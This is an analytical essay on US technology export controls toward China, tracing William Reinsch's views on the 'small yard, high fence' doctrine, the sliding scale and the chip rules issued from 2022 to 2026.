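# William Reinsch on "small yard, high fence" and the breadth of US technology controls

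## What Sullivan announced in 2022 and what it replaced

"Small yard, high fence" is a slogan for strictly controlling exports of a few sensitive technologies while leaving other trade open. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, adopted it in October 2022 to describe US policy towards China. Less than a month earlier, he had said that the United States must keep as large a lead as it can in certain technologies, including advanced computer chips. The two statements can be parts of one policy, but a country that always wants a bigger lead will keep finding reasons to control more things, and critics of US technology controls say this has happened since.

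After 20 years as a congressional aide, William Reinsch became under secretary of commerce for export administration in the Clinton administration, in charge of US controls on dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). He then spent 15 years as president of the National Foreign Trade Council, a business association, and later held the Scholl Chair at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, according to *William Alan Reinsch*, his CSIS biography. He retired on 29 March 2026 but still writes his column there. Readers may want to weigh his business tie, since the council had 300 member companies and counted opposition to unilateral sanctions among its causes, according to *William A. Reinsch*, an older biography from the think tank ITIF. But he was already arguing for a shorter control list in April 2000, while still in government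 and before he joined the council, in a speech titled *Export Controls and Nonproliferation in a Globalized Economy*.

Reinsch thinks officials can go wrong in two directions, and he defined both in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* (2026), a CSIS column. Under-control means that a rival gets technology that gives it dangerous military capabilities. Over-control does its damage in two ways. It cuts off sales that high-tech companies need to pay for their next generation of products, and it pushes foreign buyers towards other suppliers and other countries towards building their own version. (The substitute may be worse than the American product, but it is better than nothing.)

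### How a US export control works

Export controls require a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items. Its Commerce Control List describes each item by technical specification. The list had about 2,400 entries when the GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined it in *Export Controls* (April 2002).

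Listing an item does not by itself prevent its sale. Many listed items need a licence only for particular destinations, and sometimes the buyer or the intended use triggers the requirement. The exporter applies to BIS, and officials from Defense, State and other departments review the application. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. For China in 2002, the general policy was to approve applications unless the item would contribute directly and significantly to specific areas of the Chinese military. A "presumption of denial", under which refusal is the default, is much harsher.

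The Entity List restricts exports by buyer instead of by product. It names foreign organisations and people whose activities BIS considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or likely to become so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), sellers need a licence to ship them items on the Commerce Control List and other items too, so a fairly ordinary product can require permission because of who ordered it. A listed company can get around this by setting up a shell company under a name that isn't on the list.

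US rules also cover goods that Americans neither make nor ship. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for an item made abroad if the maker used US technology, software or equipment. In 2020 BIS extended the rule to any firm that used such tools to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. A chip factory in Taiwan that used American machines therefore needed a US licence to fill a Huawei order.

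Other supplier countries have no duty to copy any of this. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that the 42 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement keep a common list of sensitive items, but each decides for itself what to sell and to whom. If one country imposes a control without the other suppliers, known as a unilateral control, the buyer can still buy from them.

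### The sliding scale

As products get faster, any control that relies on a technical threshold starts to cover ordinary machines as well as the exotic ones it originally covered. In his April 2000 speech, Reinsch noted that Intel's new Itanium chip would run at 23 times the level that the United States had controlled as a "supercomputer" in 1993.

The government usually responded by raising the threshold. In January 2002 the president announced that the limit for computers going to countries such as China, India and Russia would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 millions of theoretical operations per second, a measure of computing speed, according to a second GAO report titled *Export Controls* (August 2002). The control would therefore no longer cover a computer rated at 100,000. Foreign buyers could get better computers than before, but not the newest American ones. This was the sliding scale,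 which allowed a rival to advance as long as it stayed one or two generations behind.

In chipmaking, the US practice was to keep China at least two generations behind, which the GAO put at three to four years in its April report. The industry counts a new generation each time it shrinks the smallest features on a chip. In 1999 US factories were making 0.18-micron features and Chinese factories were two generations behind at 0.35, with 0.25 in between. By 2001–02 US factories had reached 0.13 microns and China's best factories 0.18, so the gap was down to one generation. The GAO found that the United States was the only Wassenaar member that considered China's purchases of chipmaking equipment a cause for concern, which largely explains why the gap had shrunk.

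The sliding scale that Sullivan rejected two decades later was also informal, closer to a working habit than a written doctrine. The regulations never mentioned a two-generation gap. The Commerce, Defense and State departments told the GAO that it was wrong to treat such a gap as the goal of US policy, although Commerce acknowledged in its comments a two-generation limit on certain exports of chipmaking equipment. A former under secretary for export administration, whom the GAO did not name, also confirmed the practice. No agency had studied the cumulative effect of years of such exports on US security.

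### The speech of 16 September 2022

Sullivan made the announcement at a technology summit in Washington, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit* (2022). He started from the idea that a few technologies matter far more than the rest, with perhaps 20 percent of them accounting for 80 percent of success. He then named three families of technology: computing, including microelectronics, quantum information systems and artificial intelligence; biotechnology and biomanufacturing; and clean energy. He called leadership in each "a national security imperative".

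Export controls came later in the speech and took up only a few sentences. Sullivan said the United States had to revisit the premise of "relative" advantage. Under the earlier approach, which he called a "sliding scale", the country needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He explained the change by saying, "That is not the strategic environment we are in today." Because some technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, are foundational, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

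Sullivan's wording matters for later arguments. He called for the largest possible lead in "certain technologies", not in all three families, which he had introduced mainly as fields for investment. Chips were the only examples he named, but he introduced them with "such as", so the list was open from the start.

He also said little about why the environment had changed, beyond a remark near the end about a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership" with almost limitless resources. Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official turned export-control lawyer, explained the change a few weeks later in an interview with Schneider and Zhang (2022), *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*. Wolf said that after the Cold War, controls had covered items with an identifiable link to weapons, such as chips that could withstand radiation or used a frequency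 found in military radar. China's practice of buying commercial technology to modernise its armed forces had made that test look too narrow. Wolf read Sullivan's speech as giving controls a new purpose, which is a bigger change than seeking a longer lead. They could now cover commercial products several steps removed from any weapon, because those products multiply what a military and an economy can do.

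### The October rule and the small yard

BIS turned the speech into regulation on 7 October 2022, as described in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rule added chipmaking equipment, certain advanced computing chips and computers containing those chips to the Commerce Control List. It also required licences for items going to Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below (a smaller number means a newer generation), working-memory chips at 18 nanometres or less, or storage chips with 128 layers or more. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case on those owned by multinationals. "US persons" needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at such factories, even if they shipped nothing. BIS also extended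 its rules to more foreign-made goods for supercomputers in China and for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

Sullivan used the slogan five days later, on 12 October, at Georgetown University, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy* (2022). It does not appear in the prepared text of the September speech. He said that think tanks and universities had discussed a "small yard, high fence" for years, and added, "We are now implementing it." "Chokepoints for foundational technologies have to be inside" the yard, he said. He called the new chip restrictions "carefully tailored" and justified them by citing military and surveillance uses, such as hypersonic missiles and weapons of mass destruction.

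At a public briefing on the rule the next day, BIS tied the new controls to the aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible", according to *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter. The administration had thus used both statements to explain the same rule within two days.

Sullivan used the slogan again on 27 April 2023 at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023). Answering Beijing's charge of a "technology blockade", he said the controls covered "a narrow slice of technology" and would stay focused on technology "that could tilt the military balance". He added that US-China trade had set a record in 2022.

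### How many technologies, and how far ahead

"Small yard" limits how many technologies a government controls, while "as large of a lead as possible" sets how far ahead it tries to stay in those technologies. A government could control a handful of technologies and hold its rival as far back as it can in each. On paper, that is what Sullivan described, and the high fence is the strictness that a maximal lead requires. A government could also keep a long control list and remove items once they are two generations old.

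Wolf's reaction suggests that the combination was at least plausible in October 2022. Many of the companies the rule affected were his clients, so he had good reason to complain about its breadth. Instead, he told Schneider that it was comprehensive but "really tailored" to high-performance computing and advanced chips, and clearly meant to leave the supply chains for older chips alone.

Under the sliding scale, old products leave the controlled set as new ones enter it. The aim of a maximal lead doesn't provide for removing old products. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, notes in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* (2026) that leading manufacturers were already producing at 7 and 5 nanometres when BIS drew its line for logic chips at 16 and 14. So the controlled range extended well behind the frontier from the start, and it gets wider with every new generation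 unless somebody moves the line, even if nobody adds a technology to the yard.

The supply chain also tends to widen the controls. Wolf explained that modern weapons depend on advanced computing, which depends on advanced chips, which depend on specialised machines and software, which depend on the services of skilled people. Controlling each link is reasonable if the aim is the largest possible lead in chips. Each link also brings in more products and more companies, most of whose business is commercial. The yard still holds one technology, but a good part of an industry may need licences. Sullivan never said whether "small" referred to the number of technologies or the number of firms.

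If the goal is the largest possible lead, there is also no point at which the lead is large enough. An official who wants to keep China two generations behind can work out whether a sale would break that limit, but one who wants the largest possible lead has a reason to refuse almost any sale that would help China. Sullivan's Brookings test, whether a technology could tilt the military balance, might supply the missing limit, but he also used the much looser word "foundational."

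Triolo goes further and calls the doctrine "somewhat contradictory", arguing that officials made the yard enormous by also declaring biotechnology and green technology national security concerns. This seems too strong as a reading of the 2022 texts, since the October rule covered neither field. He also complains that nobody ever settled what counts as "advanced", which is harder to answer.

Reinsch formed his view before most of this was public. In *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* (2022), a column he wrote within days of the September speech, he took the talk of a larger lead to mean that Washington was abandoning its long-standing policy of "higher fences around a smaller number of items". Sullivan announced the "small yard, high fence" approach at Georgetown a few weeks later.

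## How wide Reinsch thinks controls should reach

Reinsch helped originate the "higher fences" policy that he accused Sullivan of abandoning. In *The Rant Continues* (2022), a CSIS column published a few weeks before Sullivan's September speech, he recalled being among the first to call for "higher fences around a smaller number of items" in the 1990s. He said officials in every administration since had given the same speech. He continued to argue for the policy after he left government, and FreightWaves reported in *'Higher fences' for fewer controlled exports* that he told an export-control conference in the Obama years that any reform should follow it.

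Reinsch's argument is mostly about enforcement. BIS has limited staff to review licences and catch violators, and a long control list makes them spend time on goods that a rival can easily get elsewhere. "If you try to control everything, you end up controlling nothing," Reinsch wrote. He would rather not control anything "where the technology horse has long since left the barn".

Reinsch doesn't expect even a short list of controls to stop all smuggling. In a 2022 interview with The China Project, *How did a Chinese chipmaking firm get through the U.S. export ban?*, he said that a government that wants its adversary to get nothing is "doomed", because smugglers have been beating export controls since 1949. He said an attainable goal is for the adversary to get a third of what it wants, pay ten times as much and wait five years instead of two. This seems like a sensible standard, but it is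 hard to check because nobody can observe what China would have bought without the control.

Reinsch wrote the column to answer a Wall Street Journal article that criticised BIS for approving 94 percent of applications to export technology to China. He replied that the rate had been around 90 percent for at least 30 years, because companies don't apply when they expect a refusal. Many approvals were also trivial, since a company on the Entity List needs a licence to receive even a coffee mug. He is right that a high approval rate doesn't show that BIS is lax, but it doesn't show that BIS is strict either, because companies would adjust their applications to a lenient policy too. To judge how strict BIS is, one would need to know what the approved licences covered, and Reinsch complained that the article gave little detail about that.

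### The old slogan and Sullivan's

Reinsch and Sullivan both wanted strict controls on a few things, but Reinsch was asking for cuts to the existing list. His "smaller number" meant fewer items than the list already had. Sullivan adopted the phrase "small yard, high fence" while defending an addition to the list.

Reinsch also started from what the government could enforce when choosing what to control, while Sullivan started from which technologies were "foundational". Congress had already used that word in 2018, when it told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies and consider controlling them. By 2021 Reinsch was arguing against using that label to justify broader controls on chips.

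Reinsch does not appear to have used or judged the phrase "small yard, high fence," though he disagrees with the policy. His October 2022 column, *Export Control*, mentions the Georgetown speech in which Sullivan adopted the phrase but does not quote it.

Reinsch had already identified the main weakness of such slogans in his 2006 *Remarks to the Practicing Law Institute*. He said that most of the key people in the debate still gave the "higher fences" speech, but that there was "no agreement on what else should be inside the fence" beyond nuclear weapons components and stealth technology. People who disagree about nearly every item can all endorse that slogan or Sullivan's version of it.

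### His verdict on the 2022 change

Reinsch had doubts about the sliding scale before Sullivan rejected it. In *Export Control Policy Rears Its Ugly Head Once Again* (2021), he wrote that it was fair to ask whether the approach had "run out of gas" against an adversary with the will and the resources to develop its own technology. But he opposed the proposed remedy of controlling chips more broadly and re-controlling older ones that US companies were free to sell. He thought this would "only make things worse" because the technology had already left and US industry needed the revenue.

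The following summer, US officials were reportedly pressing ASML, a Dutch maker of some of the world's most sophisticated chipmaking machines, to stop selling some of its older equipment to Chinese chipmakers. In *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge* (2022), Reinsch gave the administration credit for targeting tools and for working with another supplier country. But he was not convinced that the US should deny China tools it already had, particularly during a chip shortage. He also thought it might be too late anyway, given a recent report that China was making 7-nanometre chips.

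His first response to Sullivan's speech was mostly critical. He complained that Sullivan had not recognised the potential cost to high-tech companies, and warned that the change could take the country "back to the Cold War days". After BIS published the October rule, he conceded more, writing that simply keeping China behind "may no longer be enough" and that business "cannot claim our old policy still has gas in the tank".

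Nearly two months after the rule, in *Export Controls: The Dust Begins to Settle* (2022), Reinsch said he had "mixed feelings" about the end of "a 30-year policy I had a hand in creating". He expected the rule to achieve its objective in the short run. It covered less than 1 percent of chips being sold, and most close observers thought it relatively airtight. But he called it a gamble that could leave the United States weaker in the long run.

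A 2023 article suggests how Reinsch could believe that the old policy had weakened and still object to the obvious replacement, which was to re-control old chips. In *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains*, he and his CSIS colleague Emily Benson credited the old policy with three effects: it denied China the most advanced technology, earned US companies money for research, and reduced China's incentive to develop alternatives. They thought the last effect had diminishing returns, since China had chosen independent development years before. The other two effects could survive that choice, so Reinsch could still think that re-controlling old chips would give up revenue for little gain.

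His statements about Chinese buyers are harder to reconcile. In August 2022 he called case-by-case licensing "the only approach that makes any sense". By October he had changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, writing that there were no longer "any reliable end-users in China", because Beijing's doctrine of civil-military fusion expects civilian companies to support the armed forces. He concluded that the US policy of distinguishing civilian buyers from military ones, in place for more than 25 years, was "no longer viable". Licensing officers who can't trust any buyer can still judge the product, but they have much less to decide case by case.

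He also didn't say what should replace the old policy. In the October column, he faulted both China hawks and business for failing to offer a better plan. He then asked the administration to keep seeking a balance between over-control and under-control, which is advice about its general attitude more than about which chips to license.

### Did Sullivan say he would degrade China's military?

Reinsch reported in October 2022 that the administration would "now seek to actively degrade China's military capabilities", and he and Benson repeated this reading in 2023. If this reading is accurate, the new policy went further than seeking a longer lead, because degrading China's military means making it worse, not just ensuring that it improves more slowly than the US military.

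Sullivan's September text is more guarded. He said sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment, and concluded from this that export controls could impose costs on "adversaries, and even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". He didn't name China in that passage. When he used the slogan at Georgetown, he described the high fence as preventive, saying competitors should not be able to use American and allied technology to undermine American and allied security.

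Reinsch's first paraphrase, in September, was close to this. He wrote of "degrading our adversaries' battlefield capabilities", with the actions against Russia as a template. By October he was writing about China rather than adversaries in general, and he described degrading its capabilities as something the administration would "actively" seek, not just something controls could do "over time". It probably matters that he had used the word "degrading" before Sullivan did. In the summer he had described the pressure on ASML as a hint of a new policy of "degrading" China's capabilities.

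His reading is still a reasonable inference. Sullivan put the Russia example straight after the call for the largest possible lead, and said it showed what export controls in general could do. Reinsch also explained that degrading meant, in practice, re-controlling some items the government had previously allowed companies to export, and the new rules did that. But the claim that Sullivan announced an aim of degrading China's military is Reinsch's interpretation, not a quotation.

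### Where he would draw the line

Reinsch has said a good deal about how to decide which technologies to control, and his reactions to particular proposals show roughly how broad he thinks controls should be. He has never published a list of the technologies he would control.

He prefers licensing officers to judge the item, the buyer and the use, instead of banning whole categories. In 2006 the Commerce Department proposed to require a licence for 47 items if the exporter knew that they were going to a "military end use" in China. Reinsch liked the move towards controlling by use, which he had predicted before leaving office. He objected to almost everything else. The definition was so broad that it might catch ordinary components that go into both civilian and military products. None of the 47 items had previously been under national security controls, a good number seemed to be made in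 China itself, and the other main Wassenaar members were not applying such a rule to China. (He was then president of the National Foreign Trade Council, whose members would have had to comply.)

He took a similar view of a 2020 plan to tighten the rules on Huawei. Foreign-made goods could go to Huawei without a US licence if controlled American content made up no more than 25 percent of them. Some officials wanted to cut the limit to 10 percent and count all American content, controlled or not. The Commerce Department supported the change and the Defense Department resisted it, which reversed their usual roles. In *Walk the Line* (2020), Reinsch sided with Defense. He thought it understood that the armed forces depend on healthy commercial technology companies.

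Case-by-case judgement has a problem that Reinsch himself described in a 2025 column, *Export Controls: The Perennial Debate Continues*. People who want tighter controls argue that a sale "could" harm national security. Their opponents can reply that the probability is close to zero, but they can't show that it is zero, so they often lose. Reinsch does not say how likely harm must be before an official should refuse a licence. Without a threshold, two careful officials could reach opposite decisions on the same application.

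Reinsch would also control the means of making a technology more tightly than the product. Unlike a chip, a machine that makes chips helps a country build an industry that can compete with America's. He said in 2006 that the ability to make things and develop new generations of them mattered more than the things themselves, and in 2021 he called the Biden administration's focus on chipmaking technology "the right approach".

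The case for this preference now looks weaker. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a CSIS report that Reinsch wrote with colleagues, argues that existing controls on US chipmaking equipment encourage China to develop its own tools and buy more from third countries, which ultimately hinders US technology leadership. Tools may still be the better target when every major supplier takes part, but if some don't, controlling tools may just move the orders to them.

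So a lot depends on joint action. Reinsch likes to quote Eric Hirschhorn, another former under secretary, who compared unilateral controls to "damming half the river". The comparison suits chipmaking equipment, since the United States is neither the only producer nor the leader. In August 2022 Reinsch assured readers that Washington was "damming the entire river", but in October BIS surprised him by issuing its rule before the other main supplier countries had agreed to anything. Nearly two months later there was still no agreement, and he predicted that the others would cooperate tacitly while keeping their commercial options open. He and Benson later noted that Japan had imposed additional chip controls of its own by July 2023, so his prediction was somewhat too pessimistic.

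Supporters of broader controls object to the whole outlook. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), in a report on BIS, called for the bureau's "fossilized licensing bureaucracy" to break with a "post-Cold War, free trade mentality". It wanted the government to do more to fence off Chinese commercial activity that threatens US security. This would extend controls beyond the particular technologies Reinsch wants to protect to much of what a rival's companies do. His October 2022 remark about end users gives the committee some support, because if any Chinese company may have to help the military, it is harder to say which commercial activity is harmless.

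### The CSIS reports of 2023 and 2024

Reinsch and several colleagues made more detailed proposals in three CSIS reports, though he may not have favoured every recommendation equally.

The first, *Optimizing Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2023), by Reinsch, Benson and colleagues, looked at chips, quantum technology, AI, biotechnology and intangible goods such as data. On chips, they recommended keeping the current controls but treating them as a "moving target", according to *How to use it* (2023), the Hinrich Foundation's guide to the report. They also recommended denying licences for controlled chips to all end users in China. This is probably the clearest answer to the puzzle about case-by-case licensing. Denying every licence makes the fence as high as it can be, while the yard stays small because older chips leave it. The policy is also much stricter than Reinsch's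 reputation as a friend of exporters would suggest.

For quantum technology they wanted light or flexible controls, because they thought heavy ones could stunt a young industry. But they wanted to extend the system to data, even though they favoured a small yard. They proposed a new category on the Commerce Control List for intangibles, which would let the government require licences for certain bulk transfers of data, with a presumption of denial where users had not agreed to the export. They left open how many users' records would count as "bulk". The extension may be justified, but export controls have mostly left such transfers alone.

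In the second report, Reinsch, Denamiel and Meyers (2023) argued that a government adding controls on the most advanced technologies also has to revise its controls on the least advanced ones, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *US Should Remove Outdated Export Controls, Trim Entity List, Think Tank Says* (2023). They said the countries that the controls target could already get many items on the Commerce Control List, so the government should release the less sensitive ones that those countries can easily buy elsewhere. They also wanted a shorter Entity List. That list began as a relatively small register of suspected nuclear proliferators while Reinsch was in office. By 2022, he said, it covered "basically anybody that's doing things we don't like".

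In the third report, Reinsch, Denamiel and Schleich (2024) addressed the problem of controls that only some countries apply. Four multilateral regimes, including Wassenaar, already coordinate controls on weapons and dual-use goods. According to *New Export Control Regime Proposed for Critical Technologies*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, they thought these regimes could not keep up with new technologies because of their membership, scope and decision-making procedures. They proposed a Regime on Critical and Emerging Technologies to coordinate export controls, government investment and rules for using the technologies. Within it, a small regime for each technology, made up of the countries most important to its supply chain, would set the controls.

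Russia's membership of three of the four old regimes is a serious problem, and cooperation in them has suffered since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the Commerce Department tried to get round this by imposing new controls on advanced quantum, chip and 3D-printing technologies, while exempting countries that it judged to have comparable controls from some licence requirements (Fortnam, 2024, *Commerce levies controls on quantum, semiconductor tech, with new exception for partners*). The exemption rewards countries for acting together and does not need Russia's consent. It falls short of what Reinsch and his co-authors wanted, because Washington alone decides which controls are comparable.

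### AI chips for the Gulf

In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell millions of advanced AI chips to buyers in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, argued that countries which could not buy American chips would turn to China, and the United States would lose its lead. Reinsch recognised the argument from the late 1990s, when people said that if other countries were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better that they buy American.

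Reinsch thought that selling widely to trustworthy partners was "the right policy" and would help keep the United States ahead, but that it was being applied to "the wrong countries". He called Saudi Arabia and the Emirates "notorious sieves". He said that export control enforcers had very little confidence that technology sent there would stay there, and that it would more likely pass through intermediaries to Russia or China. He thought Sacks was "naive" to treat the two countries as trusted partners, and that the government still needed to examine sales case by case and country by country.

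It's unclear how strong this objection is. Reinsch relied on the general opinion of enforcement officials and cited no specific cases of diversion. He also mentioned that most of the buyers were US companies, without saying whether this made diversion less likely. Still, he was asking for tighter restrictions than a Republican White House wanted, on a sale that would have earned American chipmakers a lot of money.

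In 2026 he made the same complaint about everyone who wants to "flood the zone" with American technology. He wrote that some of it will reach China and Russia through careless sellers or criminals. He thought such leaks hadn't made much difference when the United States had no hostile rival close behind it, but could now make "a lot of difference" because China was so near in AI.

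## Why the controlled set keeps growing

Reinsch's main prediction about the October 2022 rule, in *The Dust Begins to Settle*, was that "the universe of controlled items is guaranteed to grow over time". The rule then covered less than 1 percent of the chips being sold. He expected growth because BIS had set a fixed technical ceiling instead of one that would rise as American chips improved. Even if officials added nothing to the rule, he thought its effect would become much greater within a few years. He also worried that they would add to it, as rumour suggested, and that it would then become "unwieldy".

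### A fixed ceiling and a moving one

Suppose exporters need a licence for any chip that scores 800 or more on a performance test, and that threshold stays fixed. A company sells a mid-range chip that scores 100 and replaces it every two years with one that is twice as fast.

| Year | Company's current chip | Fixed ceiling | Sliding ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 |
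| 4 | 400 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 800 | 800 | 6,400 |

Under the fixed ceiling, the company needs a licence for its mid-range chip in year six, even though the rule has not changed. Under a sliding scale that doubles the ceiling every two years, the chip stays at one eighth of the limit indefinitely. A faster chip that scores 1,000 needs a licence in year zero under either system, but from year two onward it needs one only under the fixed ceiling.

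Slower progress only delays when the chip reaches the ceiling. Its performance has to double three times, so it would get there in nine years instead of six if each doubling took three years instead of two. "Guaranteed" is still a little strong, because some products, such as the chip in a washing machine, don't need to get faster and may never reach the ceiling. Officials can also raise the ceiling. Reinsch was forecasting what would happen if they left it unchanged, and they changed the rules repeatedly over the next four years.

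### Buyers, motives and the word "could"

China's policy of civil-military fusion gives officials a reason to control more items even if chips stop improving. In *Trade Controls Are a Limited Tool of Foreign Policy* (2020), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Reinsch recalled that US officials during the Cold War assumed anything sold to the Soviet Union could reach its armed forces. They only had to decide whether the Soviet Union should have the item. Later they looked at individual buyers, so they could approve a machine for a civilian company and refuse the same machine to a weapons laboratory.

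That distinction works only if the civilian company can keep the machine. China made military-civil fusion part of its national strategy in 2014. The policy gives the government legal authority to make companies hand products to the armed forces without the exporting country's consent, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Expanding Export Controls and Military-Civil Fusion*. A civilian buyer's promise not to pass on the machine is therefore much less reliable, even if the buyer is honest. This is why Reinsch concluded in October 2022 that China had no reliable end users left, and he expected "a return to the Cold War days of broad, blanket controls".

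Triolo thinks US officials make too much of the policy. He calls it vague and diffuse, and says armed forces everywhere draw on civilian technology. He is right that Beijing's legal power to take products doesn't show how often it uses that power. But a licensing officer has to consider what might happen after the sale, and cannot rule out that Beijing will use it.

This is the "could" argument that Reinsch complained about in 2025, applied to a whole country. BIS reasoned the same way in November 2026. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the bureau wrote that computing power "can be used" to train models "capable of supporting" military and intelligence activities that "could threaten" US security. An exporter would find it very hard to disprove a chain of three possibilities. Still, BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops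 use, because it did not think they posed the same threat. So officials sometimes decide that a possible harm is too remote to justify a control.

Reinsch also noticed in 2022 that the government had begun to impose controls because of human rights abuses and forced labour. He said this might not be a bad thing, but that it turned export controls into "a sanction regime rather than a technology transfer regime", and he doubted that the Commerce Department had the budget to enforce it. These grounds can widen the controlled set a lot, because a product doesn't have to be advanced to help a government abuse people. But they explain little of the growth in chip controls, which BIS has justified mostly by citing weapons and military modernisation, though it has also cited surveillance.

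### From technology to money

In July 2021 Sullivan said the administration was looking at American investments abroad that "could circumvent the spirit of export controls". Reinsch called this "a bad idea" in *Controlling Investment* (2021), a CSIS column. Congress had considered controls on outbound investment in 2018 and decided, with the Trump administration's agreement, to control the technology instead. A US company could build a factory in China, but it already needed a licence to send controlled technology there. Reinsch thought reviewing the investment as well would be redundant, and he read the word "spirit" as "effectively an admission" that investors were not evading the actual controls.

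He also doubted that companies would know which investments to report. He expected the government to name a few technologies and then add a catch-all for anything else it might consider a problem. Nervous investors would flood officials with reports of harmless investments, while more cautious ones would keep their money at home or not invest at all.

President Biden created controls on outbound investment anyway, in an executive order of 9 August 2023. CSIS's *A New National Security Instrument* called it "a seismic broadening" of the US toolkit. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS gave the best answer to Reinsch's redundancy argument in testimony to a congressional commission. Kilcrease (2024) said that investors can pass on "critical, non-technical industrial knowhow", which export controls cannot cover. Advice on how to run a company or find customers may help a Chinese chipmaker without involving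 any technology that needs a licence.

Her argument doesn't address Reinsch's practical worry about filings. But CSIS's *The United States Prepares to Screen Outbound Investment* describes the administration's plan as "significantly narrower" than earlier proposals, and a narrow programme should cause less confusion than the one he imagined. Even so, the yard now included a kind of activity that both parties had chosen to leave out five years earlier.

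### What the rules added from 2023 to 2026

BIS made its first big revision to its 2022 rule in October 2023, saying in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it meant "to expand the scope" of that rule. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had responded to the 2022 rule by making chips for China that exchanged data with other chips too slowly to need a licence. This was legal, but BIS believed the new chips were nearly as good as the restricted ones for training AI models. It therefore dropped the data-exchange test and began to measure performance density, which is a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimetres.

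Under the new test, a data-centre chip needs a full licence for China if it scores at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. A hypothetical chip that scores 2,000 would need a licence if it measured 300 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.7, but not if it measured 1,000 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, BIS probably added the density test because lowering the ceiling to 1,600 alone would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control.

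Gaming chips that score 4,800 or more, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, still came under the controls and now need an expedited licence for China. This is the clearest sign of Reinsch's mechanism in the record, since chips made for video games had reached a ceiling that officials set with AI training in mind. But rising performance was not the only cause, because the new rule also removed the data-exchange test. The density limit may later bring in more chips without a rule change, since it is also a fixed number and chips tend to get denser as manufacturing improves.

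The revision also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. CSET expected BIS to block the sale of an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba but to allow a sale to a French cloud company's subsidiary there. The outcome depends on the parent company's nationality, whether or not anyone has linked the buyer to the military. That is close to the blanket controls Reinsch had predicted a year earlier. BIS did narrow one part of the 2022 rule, replacing a broad control on products that contain advanced chips with nine named categories.

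In December 2024 BIS added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on. It also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, including toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies. The controls grew because officials chose to add these items and names, not because products had advanced past an existing technical limit.

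The Biden administration attempted its largest expansion of the controls in January 2025, days before it left office. The AI Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and would have controlled the weights of certain AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May, after protests from industry and US partners, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the category for model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

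BIS made other retreats. In September 2025 it extended Entity List restrictions to listed companies' affiliates, then suspended the change for a year from November in exchange for China suspending new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming denial. That lowered the fence without shrinking the yard, because the H200 still needs a licence.

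Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad. CSET pointed out this gap in 2023 and expected BIS to deal with it within about a year. BIS addressed it in its rule of 19 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. It also made it harder for chip factories to show that a customer's design falls outside the controls.

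"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the same processing score, so BIS's newest rule sets another fixed limit, this time for data centres. Reaching it takes 2,500 chips at the 4,800 ceiling, but if chip performance doubles every two years, about 310 chips will be enough after six years. As chips improve, smaller and smaller data centres will exceed the limit.

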